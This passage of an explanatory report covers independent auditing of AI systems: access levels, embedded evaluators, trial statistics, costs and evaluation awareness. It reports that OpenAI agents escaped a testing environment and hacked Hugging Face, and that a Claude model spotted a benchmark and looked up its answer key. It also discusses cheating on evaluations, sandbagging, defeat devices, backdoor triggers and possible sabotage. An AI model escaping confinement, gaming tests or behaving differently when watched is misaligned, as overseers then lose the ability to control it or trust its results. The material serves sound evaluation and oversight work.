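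The experiments support O'Neil on outcomes and Casper and colleagues on cheating and deception. They don't test the strongest part of the case for white-box access, because the deepest access they include is to activations. No probe used gradients to search for attacks, and nobody fine-tuned the audited models to look for hidden abilities. The classifiers had only five input features each. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test-set score, which overstates how well every combination performs. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a better audit method might get more out of the same resources.

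They also cite an auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. A team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to a programming interface did not. The result supports deeper access, but it is unclear whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the successful team had both. An evaluator testing for hidden objectives should ask for both.

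### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Developers worry that white-box access could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues list the audit techniques that each level of access permits, and in their list a supervised remote version permits everything that full white-box access does except copying the weights, which an evaluator rarely needs to do. In this remote version, which they call *de facto white-box access*, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator submits programs to run there. In one variant, the evaluator develops the tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. The interface needs careful design because a clever user could reconstruct the weights from some intermediate values.

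The alternative is to have the evaluator work at the company's office. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle sensitive records under confidentiality terms. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. For requirement (c), the evaluator of the example service could read the logging code on a company laptop that stays in the office.

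### What developers have granted

Outside evaluators have often worked with much less access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through a programming interface. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), and written answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

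METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had more internal access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut.

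Their staff also investigated a real incident that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted the only outside inquiry, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had at first allowed them two, according to the magazine Mother Jones.

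Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions, agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Goyal and colleagues also note that the incident didn't trigger a mandatory report under California's SB 53, which defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly.

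Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts their report mentions. Their statement is reassuring about censorship, but it cannot cover material they never saw or had no time to read. Mother Jones reports that they had so much to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time on site might have helped them as much as more documents.

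The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Retraining without parts of the data could then show what those parts contributed. The team that carried out the six-day investigation could not run the main model, so it could not test its explanations by experiment.

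In September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its announcement, which offers "some of the same internal resources" that its own researchers use. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are saved versions from different points in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones give the terms for each assessor:

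| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses the staff they may speak to and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
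| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the quality of its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
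| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further detail; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Critics doubt that this amounts to the access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise".

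OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the investigations but thinks that they fall short of Altman's commitment. (Mother Jones, which is harsher, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

The critics are right about the promise, but whether the access is enough depends on the claim being tested. Checkpoints, training data and monitoring records are suited to testing whether training rewarded subversion, and they go well beyond what METR had in June. Limits on conversation are most harmful when evaluators don't yet know what to ask for. At the example company, an engineer might mention over lunch that a debugging mode skips the logger, a fact missing from every document the evaluator thought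 to request.

An evaluator who hears such a remark also has to be able to use it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. For requirement (c), the practical answer would be to treat the engineer's remark as a lead, switch on the debugging mode and check whether the log has gaps.

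### Independence

An evaluator with excellent access may still hesitate to publish bad news about the company that granted it. In September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to give them the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data. They want evaluators to be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only narrow, time-limited redactions, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Under the letter's independence conditions, the developer must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.

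Anthropic's arrangement appears to conflict with the condition about other business. Goyal and colleagues cite its September 2026 announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Anthropic had already announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Accenture in December 2025, under which the two were forming a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model. A firm that earns money from Claude has a reason to play down its faults. Accenture's evaluations may still be unbiased, but readers of a favourable one would want to know about the connection.

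Goodfire's case is milder. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. He also thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but findings meant mainly for the developer give outsiders little assurance.

Some evaluators have their own conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and declines work that would misrepresent its results. Such rules deal with individuals, but a company that hosts evaluations voluntarily still decides whether to invite the organisation back. This is why the Forum asks in its letter for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

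An independent auditor can still address the wrong question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

### The least access for each requirement

Before signing a contract, the evaluator of the example service can ask, for each requirement, what evidence would change the verdict. If the company refuses to provide some of that evidence, other evidence may be able to replace it. For example, more trials can compensate for missing activations when the question is how often the service fails. But when the question is which model is running, no number of ordinary outputs can replace evidence from the serving software. If there is no substitute, the evaluator should narrow the conclusion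 and publish what access it was based on, since Casper and colleagues are surely right that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what the auditor could see.

The minimum levels of access below are judgements based on the evidence above. They should allow a defensible verdict, except on whether a system has hidden aims, which no level of access can yet settle.

| Kind of requirement | Least sufficient access | Why less is not enough |
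|---|---|---|
| Limit on failures in ordinary use, as in (a) | Black-box access to the live service, the request log, and the files and tool calls from each trial | Without the log, trials may come from the wrong population |
| Equal treatment of groups | A large number of outputs or past decisions, with each person's group | Small samples leave a wide margin of error |
| Resistance to deliberate attack | De facto white-box access with gradients, plus fine-tuning if users could alter the model | Black-box attacks can prove a weakness but give little assurance about the worst case |
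| No hidden aims or deception | Weights, activations and training data | Outputs can look normal, and lie detectors transfer poorly to new kinds of lie |
| Approved model only, as in (b) | Evidence from the serving software and chips that the company cannot easily alter | Two models can give much the same answers |
| Complete records, as in (c) | The logs, the logging code and a second record of what the agents did | An unlogged action leaves no visible gap |
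| Working stop command, as in (d) | A drill on the live service, a list of running agents, and the code that starts and stops them | A drill covers only the agents that somebody thought to include |
| Duties of process | Dated documents and separate interviews with the named staff | Tidy paperwork can describe reviews that hardly took place |

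## How many trials are enough, and what they cost

The evaluator of the example service can begin trials for requirement (a) once they have the request log and access to the live service. The specification sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a confidence level of 95 per cent, which together require about 30,000 trials. They could cost a few hundred dollars or more than a million, depending on what one trial involves.

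### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the service breaks the requirement in a share p of requests. A randomly drawn trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is exactly at the limit, this is the chance that a non-compliant service passes by luck. Setting it to 5 per cent and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

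For p = 1/10,000, n is 29,956. After that many trials without a failure, the evaluator can report with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

By the same arithmetic, a short run of trials without a failure establishes little. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models gain new abilities by training on their own answers. When a model solved a problem in none of 128 attempts, they concluded only that its success rate was below 2.3 per cent and did not call the problem unsolvable.

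Two papers from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing alone cannot show that software meets targets such as one failure in a billion hours, which aviation uses for its most critical systems. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years.

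Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb that if an assessor starts with no other evidence, then after a failure-free run there is an even chance of a failure within another run of the same length. After 29,956 clean requests, the example company should therefore not be surprised by a failure in the next 29,956, which is about two and a half days of traffic for a service that answers 12,000 requests a day.

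### Allowing for a few failures

One failure prevents a pass under the zero-failure rule, and a good service can easily have one. The evaluator can allow some failures by running more trials. The table gives the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence and the chance that a compliant service passes.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
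|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

A service that fails half as often as the limit permits will usually get an inconclusive result from any of these tests. To prove compliance cheaply, the company needs a failure rate several times lower than the one it promised.

The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the evaluator plans for no failures, sees one, extends the test to 47,400 trials, sees another, and extends it again to 63,000. A service exactly at the limit now has three opportunities to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 9 per cent.

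Sequential testing lets the evaluator look at the results during the test without this penalty. The method goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The evaluator chooses a failure rate below the limit, such as 1 in 100,000, and tracks the probability of the results so far at that rate divided by their probability at the limit. Each clean trial multiplies this ratio by about 1.00009, and each failure divides it by ten. The service passes when the ratio reaches 20, because a service whose failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

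With no failures, this takes about 33,300 trials, and each failure adds about 25,600. A service with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would need about 45,000 trials on average, compared with 63,000 for the fixed plan that allows two failures. The evaluator saves many more trials when the service is bad. At a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the second failure would arrive after about 2,000 trials on average and lower the ratio enough that the evaluator could reasonably stop.

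### Errors and correlated prompts

These counts assume perfect grading. If the model judge catches only 90 per cent of real failures, every number in the table rises by a ninth. Tests can also record false failures, and in a zero-failure test a single one can make a compliant service fail. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that their auditing agent had found faulty, average scores on two benchmarks for agents rose by 9.9 and 9.6 per cent, which suggests that agents had been losing marks for good work on those tasks.

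The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators often write a few hundred templates and have a model produce variations on each, and variations on one template tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials such a set is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the evaluator runs 30,000 trials, using 30 variations of each of 1,000 templates. If ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 7,700 independent trials, and a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3.9 in 10,000. If ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only 1,000 independent trials, and that limit rises to 3 in 1,000.

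Drawing each trial separately at random from the request log avoids this problem, even if many customers send similar requests, because those requests then appear in the sample in roughly the same proportion as in the log. Picking 100 customers first and taking 300 requests from each would reintroduce the problem. Either way, a sample from November's log is direct evidence only about November.

A model can also give different results on the same prompt. Xu and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with settings that should have made its answers repeatable. Nine answers changed from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. In a separate test, 8 per cent of verdicts changed when the server handled 64 requests at once, and 2 per cent changed when it handled them one at a time.

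So a system that passes a prompt once may still fail it on another run. This variation does no harm when estimating a failure rate, and the evaluator should generally spend the budget on new requests instead of repeating old ones. It matters more when the evaluator compares two releases prompt by prompt, since some verdicts will change even if the company has changed nothing. Testing the old release twice and comparing the results shows how many changes to expect. Xu and colleagues found that one such comparison was not enough, because a rule that produced no false alarms in a single comparison had a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent across 110 comparisons.

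### Attackers and forecasts from small samples

Testing on a random sample of ordinary requests gives little evidence of how a system will handle a determined attacker. If one phrasing in a million always gets the system to give prohibited help, 29,956 random trials will miss it 97 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it. A backdoor is the extreme case. Attackers can also retry a prompt that works only some of the time. One that works 1 per cent of the time gives them a 95 per cent chance of success within 299 attempts, by the same formula that sets the number of trials.

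Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test with one response per prompt will usually miss both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a billion chance, although the first is far more dangerous once millions of people use the system. They measure these probabilities on a small set of prompts and extrapolate from the largest ones to a bigger set.

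Their method takes the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and fits a straight line relating the logarithm of the number of prompts to −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. On this line, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −log p by a constant factor. Suppose the threshold elicitation probability is 1 in a million for the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest 1 in 1,000, so that −log p falls by a third. If it falls by a third again with each of the next two tenfold increases, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 prompts will succeed at least 1 time in 60.

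Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86 per cent of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

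Some of the forecasts were far off, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the answers they get. Most of the experiments used the model's word probabilities, which a purely black-box evaluator does not have. Such a forecast has no 95 per cent guarantee, so it cannot replace the pass rule for requirement (a) and is better suited to an early warning. If a forecast from 900 prompts shows serious trouble at 90,000, the company should fix the service before paying for the full test.

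### The verification tax

The title of a preprint from April 2026 suggests that audits face a more fundamental obstacle. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit. The quantity this independent researcher studies is *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims to be 90 per cent sure, the gap at that level is 10 points. Up to a constant, the best possible estimate of this error has an uncertainty of:

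(L × ε / m)<sup>1/3</sup>

In this expression, ε is the share of answers that are wrong, m is the number of answers checked against the truth, and L describes how sharply the gap can change from one confidence level to the next. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many checked answers, compared with four times for a plain failure rate. The increase is larger because the evaluator has to estimate the gap separately at many confidence levels, which leaves few answers at each. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 2.8 percentage points for calibration and 0.6 for accuracy.

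When errors are rare, the evaluator has to check more answers because the measurement must be finer. An uncertainty of one percentage point is useful when a fifth of answers are wrong, but not when only 1 in 10,000 is. If the uncertainty has to be as small as ε, the evaluator must check about L/ε² answers, or 100 million for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and L = 1. Detecting that the model is miscalibrated by about ε takes only about 1/ε answers, or 10,000. Wang also shows that an evaluator who can choose which confidence levels to test can make the full measurement with on the order of 1/ε answers.

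None of this increases the 29,956 trials for requirement (a), which concerns a plain failure rate. The bound would matter if the company used the model's stated confidence to decide which requests a person should check and promised that that confidence was accurate.

The same distinction applies to Wang's claim that the cost of verification multiplies with each step in a chain of models. When L = 2, it reaches 1,024 times the single-step cost after ten steps. An evaluator who counts failures over whole tasks needs no more trials for a ten-step agent than for a one-step agent, although each trial will cost more.

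The preprint needs independent checking. Its proofs assume that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence, and most of its evidence on chains is synthetic. The abstract reports that a model's confidence failed to predict its calibration gap in 80 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, while a later section gives 89 per cent of 14 pairs. Wang treats these non-significant correlations as support for the theory, but some are as strong as −0.50 and were probably non-significant because they came from very few data points.

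### Having the developer run most of the trials

If an evaluator cannot run enough trials, the developer could run them and the evaluator could check a sample. In the theoretical paper *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (September 2026) work out how much checking is enough when the developer may be lying. Their rules allow a small deviation, because an honest claim can be slightly off, and require rejection above some larger deviation. If g is the difference between these two deviations, the developer evaluates about 1/g² trials and the evaluator about 1/g, each multiplied by a constant.

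Imagine a company that claims that people have to correct 20 per cent of its system's answers. The contract accepts the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of it and rejects it if the true rate is more than 3 points away, so g is 2 points, or 0.02. In a simple version of the protocol:

1. The auditor collects real requests after the company has fixed the model, and sends them over.
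2. The company runs and grades all of them, and reports every result.
3. The auditor checks that the reported rate is close enough to the claim.
4. The auditor reruns a random selection and compares the results.

If the company runs about 25,000 requests, chance is unlikely to move the observed rate by more than half a percentage point. A company whose true rate was more than 3 points off would have to falsify at least 1 per cent of the results, and an auditor who reran 299 requests at random would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Without the company's help, the auditor would need more than 4,000 trials. Involving the company increases the total work, but the company pays for most of it and is also the party that benefits from a favourable result.

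For requirement (a), the protocol doesn't reduce the number of trials the auditor must run. A company can hide a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by falsifying only 1 result in 10,000, and the auditor would need about 30,000 random reruns to be 95 per cent sure of catching a false one, as many as the zero-failure test requires. The protocol is useful for claims about common outcomes, such as accuracy or how often users find an answer helpful, especially those that need expensive human grading.

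Disagreement between graders limits the protocol further. Couteau and colleagues extend it to cases where the developer and the auditor sometimes grade the same answer differently, but g must then be more than twice their average disagreement. If 2 per cent of verdicts differ, as they did between Xu and colleagues' one-at-a-time runs, g must exceed 4 percentage points, and the contract in the example would be too strict for the protocol.

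The auditor also still has to collect all the real requests. To avoid this, the parties could agree on a program that generates synthetic requests and use a future lottery result to choose which ones it produces, so that neither side can pick favourable cases. One set of results from the developer could then serve any number of auditors, each making about 1/g checks. But the certificate would cover only the synthetic requests, and would be evidence about real requests only if those resembled the synthetic ones. Every version of the protocol assumes that the developer does not swap the model during the audit, which is requirement (b).

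### What one trial costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involve writing proofs of advanced mathematics for a computer to check. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each. Failed runs accounted for 61.8 per cent of the total, because an agent that cannot find a proof can keep working until it reaches the $200 limit. These costs are estimated from public prices and may differ from actual invoices.

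At $41 each, the 29,956 trials for requirement (a) would cost about $1.2 million. At one cent each, a plausible price for a short question and answer, they would cost about $300. The $41 price comes from long mathematics tasks and is probably too high for most requests to the example service, particularly those the agent refuses at once. The table shows how the total cost depends on the limit and the unit price.

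| Limit on failures | Clean trials needed | Cost at $0.01 each | Cost at $41 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $3 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30 | $123,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $300 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | $30,000 | $123 million |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined token prices with benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The latter rose because newer models are larger and write much longer reasoning before they answer, which more than offsets the fall in price per token.

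The range of 3 to 18 is only a rough guide, because it comes from five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. It still suggests that an evaluator should not budget for next year's tests at this year's prices if the company plans to upgrade to the newest model. The evaluator has to test the model in service, so they cannot save money by choosing a cheaper one. Gundlach and colleagues report that running one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, now costs thousands of dollars for some models. They ask evaluators to publish what their tests cost, which few do.

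When trials are cheap, expert labour easily costs more than computing. Even if the service were flawless, a judge with a specificity of 0.99 would wrongly flag about 300 trials, which two people would each have to review. If each review takes ten minutes and reviewers cost $100 an hour (both assumed), the reviews cost $10,000, more than thirty times the computing bill at one cent per trial.

Preparing the test also takes labour, which the $125,606 doesn't include. Arnal and colleagues had experts with doctorates write the formal statement for each task and other experts check it. Statistical precautions can be cheap by comparison. Xu and colleagues, working with a small model, spent between nothing and $282 per error on the extra runs needed to catch seven kinds of measurement error.

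Some requirements also call for a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do the same tasks. Requirement (a) doesn't need one because its limit is an absolute number, but an evaluator would need one to test a promise that the service makes no more mistakes than a trained adviser. If three people each did 100 four-hour tasks at $100 an hour, the baseline would cost $120,000.

Staff time is the main expense of secure access. Apollo Research is placing six people with OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work, not counting secure rooms, locked-down laptops or lawyers. An evaluator who needs only black-box access avoids nearly all of this expense.

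The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If each trial takes ten minutes and the service can run 100 at once, the trials for requirement (a) take about two days. If each takes an hour, they take twelve and a half days. A company loses revenue if it holds a release until the trials finish, but otherwise its customers will be using an untested system.

### The yearly bill

Because a pass applies to one version of the system, the evaluator has to repeat the test when the company changes it:

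yearly cost = releases × requirements × (set-up + trials × unit price)

The unit price includes both computing and human review. The formula treats all requirements as equally expensive, and when they aren't, the evaluator should work out each one separately and add them up. Suppose the example company makes 12 releases a year, and preparing the test for each takes 200 hours at $100 an hour. For requirement (a) alone, the bill would be:

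| Item | Short questions at $0.01 | Long agent tasks at $41 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Computing for 29,956 trials | $300 | $1,228,000 |
| Human review | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total per release | $30,300 | $1,258,000 |
| Total for 12 releases | $364,000 | $15.1 million |

The way to save money differs between the two columns. With short questions, set-up makes up about two-thirds of the cost, so the evaluator should reuse the specification and the calibrated judge from one release to the next. Running fewer trials would save almost nothing. With long tasks, most of the cost is computing, and sequential testing or a less demanding limit could save hundreds of thousands of dollars per release. The second column also understates labour, because reading the transcript of a long task takes more than ten minutes.

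In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk system's compliance would cost its supplier about €3,000 to €7,500. That might pay for a review of documents, but not for the human review in either column. In 2023, the British government gave the body that became the AI Security Institute an initial £100 million. At the higher unit price, that would pay for about 100 tests of requirement (a), enough to test one company's monthly releases for roughly eight years.

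## Testing a system that can tell it is being tested

Passing 29,956 trials is good evidence for requirement (a) only if the service treats a trial like any other request. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, extra trials only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which is lower than its failure rate in ordinary use. This problem becomes more likely as models improve, because the skills that help a model work out what a customer wants also help it work out whether the customer is a tester.

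*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to measure how well a model finds information on the web, and noticed that the questions were too specific to come from an ordinary user. It guessed which benchmark they belonged to, found the answer key online and used it.

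Cheating also makes results hard to score. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's 2026 measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. If a rule applied to models above, say, 40 hours, it would be unclear whether it covered this one.

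A set of tasks can also become too easy for a model that isn't cheating. Once the model completes nearly all of them, the results show only that its limit is above the hardest ones. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because timing skilled people on a forty-hour task costs ten times as much as on a four-hour one. Requirement (a) largely avoids this problem, since its trials come from customers' requests, and customers will probably ask for harder things as the service improves.

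### How wrong a clean result can be

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how far test results can mislead. The calculation uses two models that give identical answers except on certain inputs, called triggers, where only one model misbehaves. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs in real use. L is the extra harm the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator sends m random test inputs, sees only the outputs, and must estimate the average harm in real use.

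A trigger can be innocuous. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone in a snowy region.

The argument has four steps:

1. All m test inputs miss the triggers with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.
2. When they all miss, the two models produce identical results, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both.
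3. The true figures for the two models differ by at least δL. Any single estimate is therefore wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them.
4. If either model is equally likely, the average error after a miss is at least half of that, or δL/4.

Multiplying by the chance of a miss gives:

average error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

Suppose triggers appear in 1 in 100,000 test inputs (ε = 0.00001) and 1 in 10 real requests (δ = 0.1), and always cause a failure (L = 1). After 10,000 random trials, the average error in the worst case is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. That is more than 200 times the limit in requirement (a). The evaluator would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour even once. The zero-failure test with 29,956 trials would pass this service 74 per cent of the time, although the service breaks the requirement in a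 tenth of real requests.

The result is a worst case. Srivastava constructs the unsafe models for the proof and acknowledges that the bounds do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way. The paper is a single-author preprint, and one of its other proofs still contains an abandoned calculation, but the bound above rests on a standard statistical argument and looks sound.

However, it applies only to random test inputs. If the evaluator chooses each input based on earlier answers, the guaranteed error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0002 percentage points in this example. To show that even a clever evaluator could miss a large gap, Srivastava has to assume that the model's deployer holds a cryptographic secret for producing triggers that the evaluator cannot find.

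In practice, the most important assumption is that the evaluator never sees real use. If the evaluator had a random sample of about 18,400 real requests, with the answers customers received and a correct verdict on each, counting the failures would estimate the failure rate to within 1 percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. The sample would contain the triggers in their usual proportion, whatever they were. Srivastava gets a more hopeful result for evaluators who can look inside the model, but those evaluators also receive samples of real use, and counting the failures in those samples would be enough.

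### What counts as a defeat device

A gap between test and use may come from a poor choice of test inputs or from a system that reacts to being tested. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, borrows a term for the latter from vehicle-emissions law, where it became famous through the Volkswagen case. An AI system contains a defeat device if it has all three of these parts:

- *Discriminator:* a measurable property of the input that is more common in tests than in use, or less common.
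- *Swap:* a change in behaviour that depends on this property and that neither the model nor its operator declares.
- *Gap:* a better result under test than in use, by the test's own stated criterion.

The definition doesn't require intent. Engineers may have installed the mechanism, or it may have emerged in training. The definition also covers sandbagging when a low score gets a model approved. Ferrara applies it to an episode from April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public.

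Ferrara does not count a safety filter that refuses a suspicious request as a defeat device, because the filter's output shows that it is refusing. Ferrara also excludes a model that only does worse on unfamiliar inputs, reasoning that no property of the input is switching its behaviour.

The formal conditions don't quite support that second exclusion. Snow is measurable and rarer in the car's tests than on the owner's roads, and the car drives worse in it, which nobody has declared. Read literally, the definition therefore says the car has a defeat device. An evaluator can distinguish this kind of weakness from a real defeat device by keeping the task the same and changing only the signs that it is a test, because a car that simply drives badly in snow will do so whether or not it is on a test track.

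### How well models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute tried to build tests that models could not tell from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the users and made up the results of tool calls, in a set-up that copied the coding agent Claude Code.

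To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers summarised tasks from records of their colleagues using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed the Claude models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as evaluations, often because the stakes were unusually high.

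Souly and colleagues conclude that they had mostly dealt with *environment-driven* awareness, which comes from unconvincing users and tools, but not with *task-driven* awareness, which comes from the request itself. Task-driven awareness may be unavoidable when a test concerns something that models are not yet asked to do. It distorts the result less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because they would trigger the same awareness there.

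The researchers also counted how often a model's output mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5's output did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without its reasoning mode and 17.1 per cent with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5's output never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. A model judge flagged a few cases, and all those that people reviewed were false alarms. This is some evidence in the models' favour, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused the research tasks, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would have done if it had accepted. Souly and colleagues add that they might not catch a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught.

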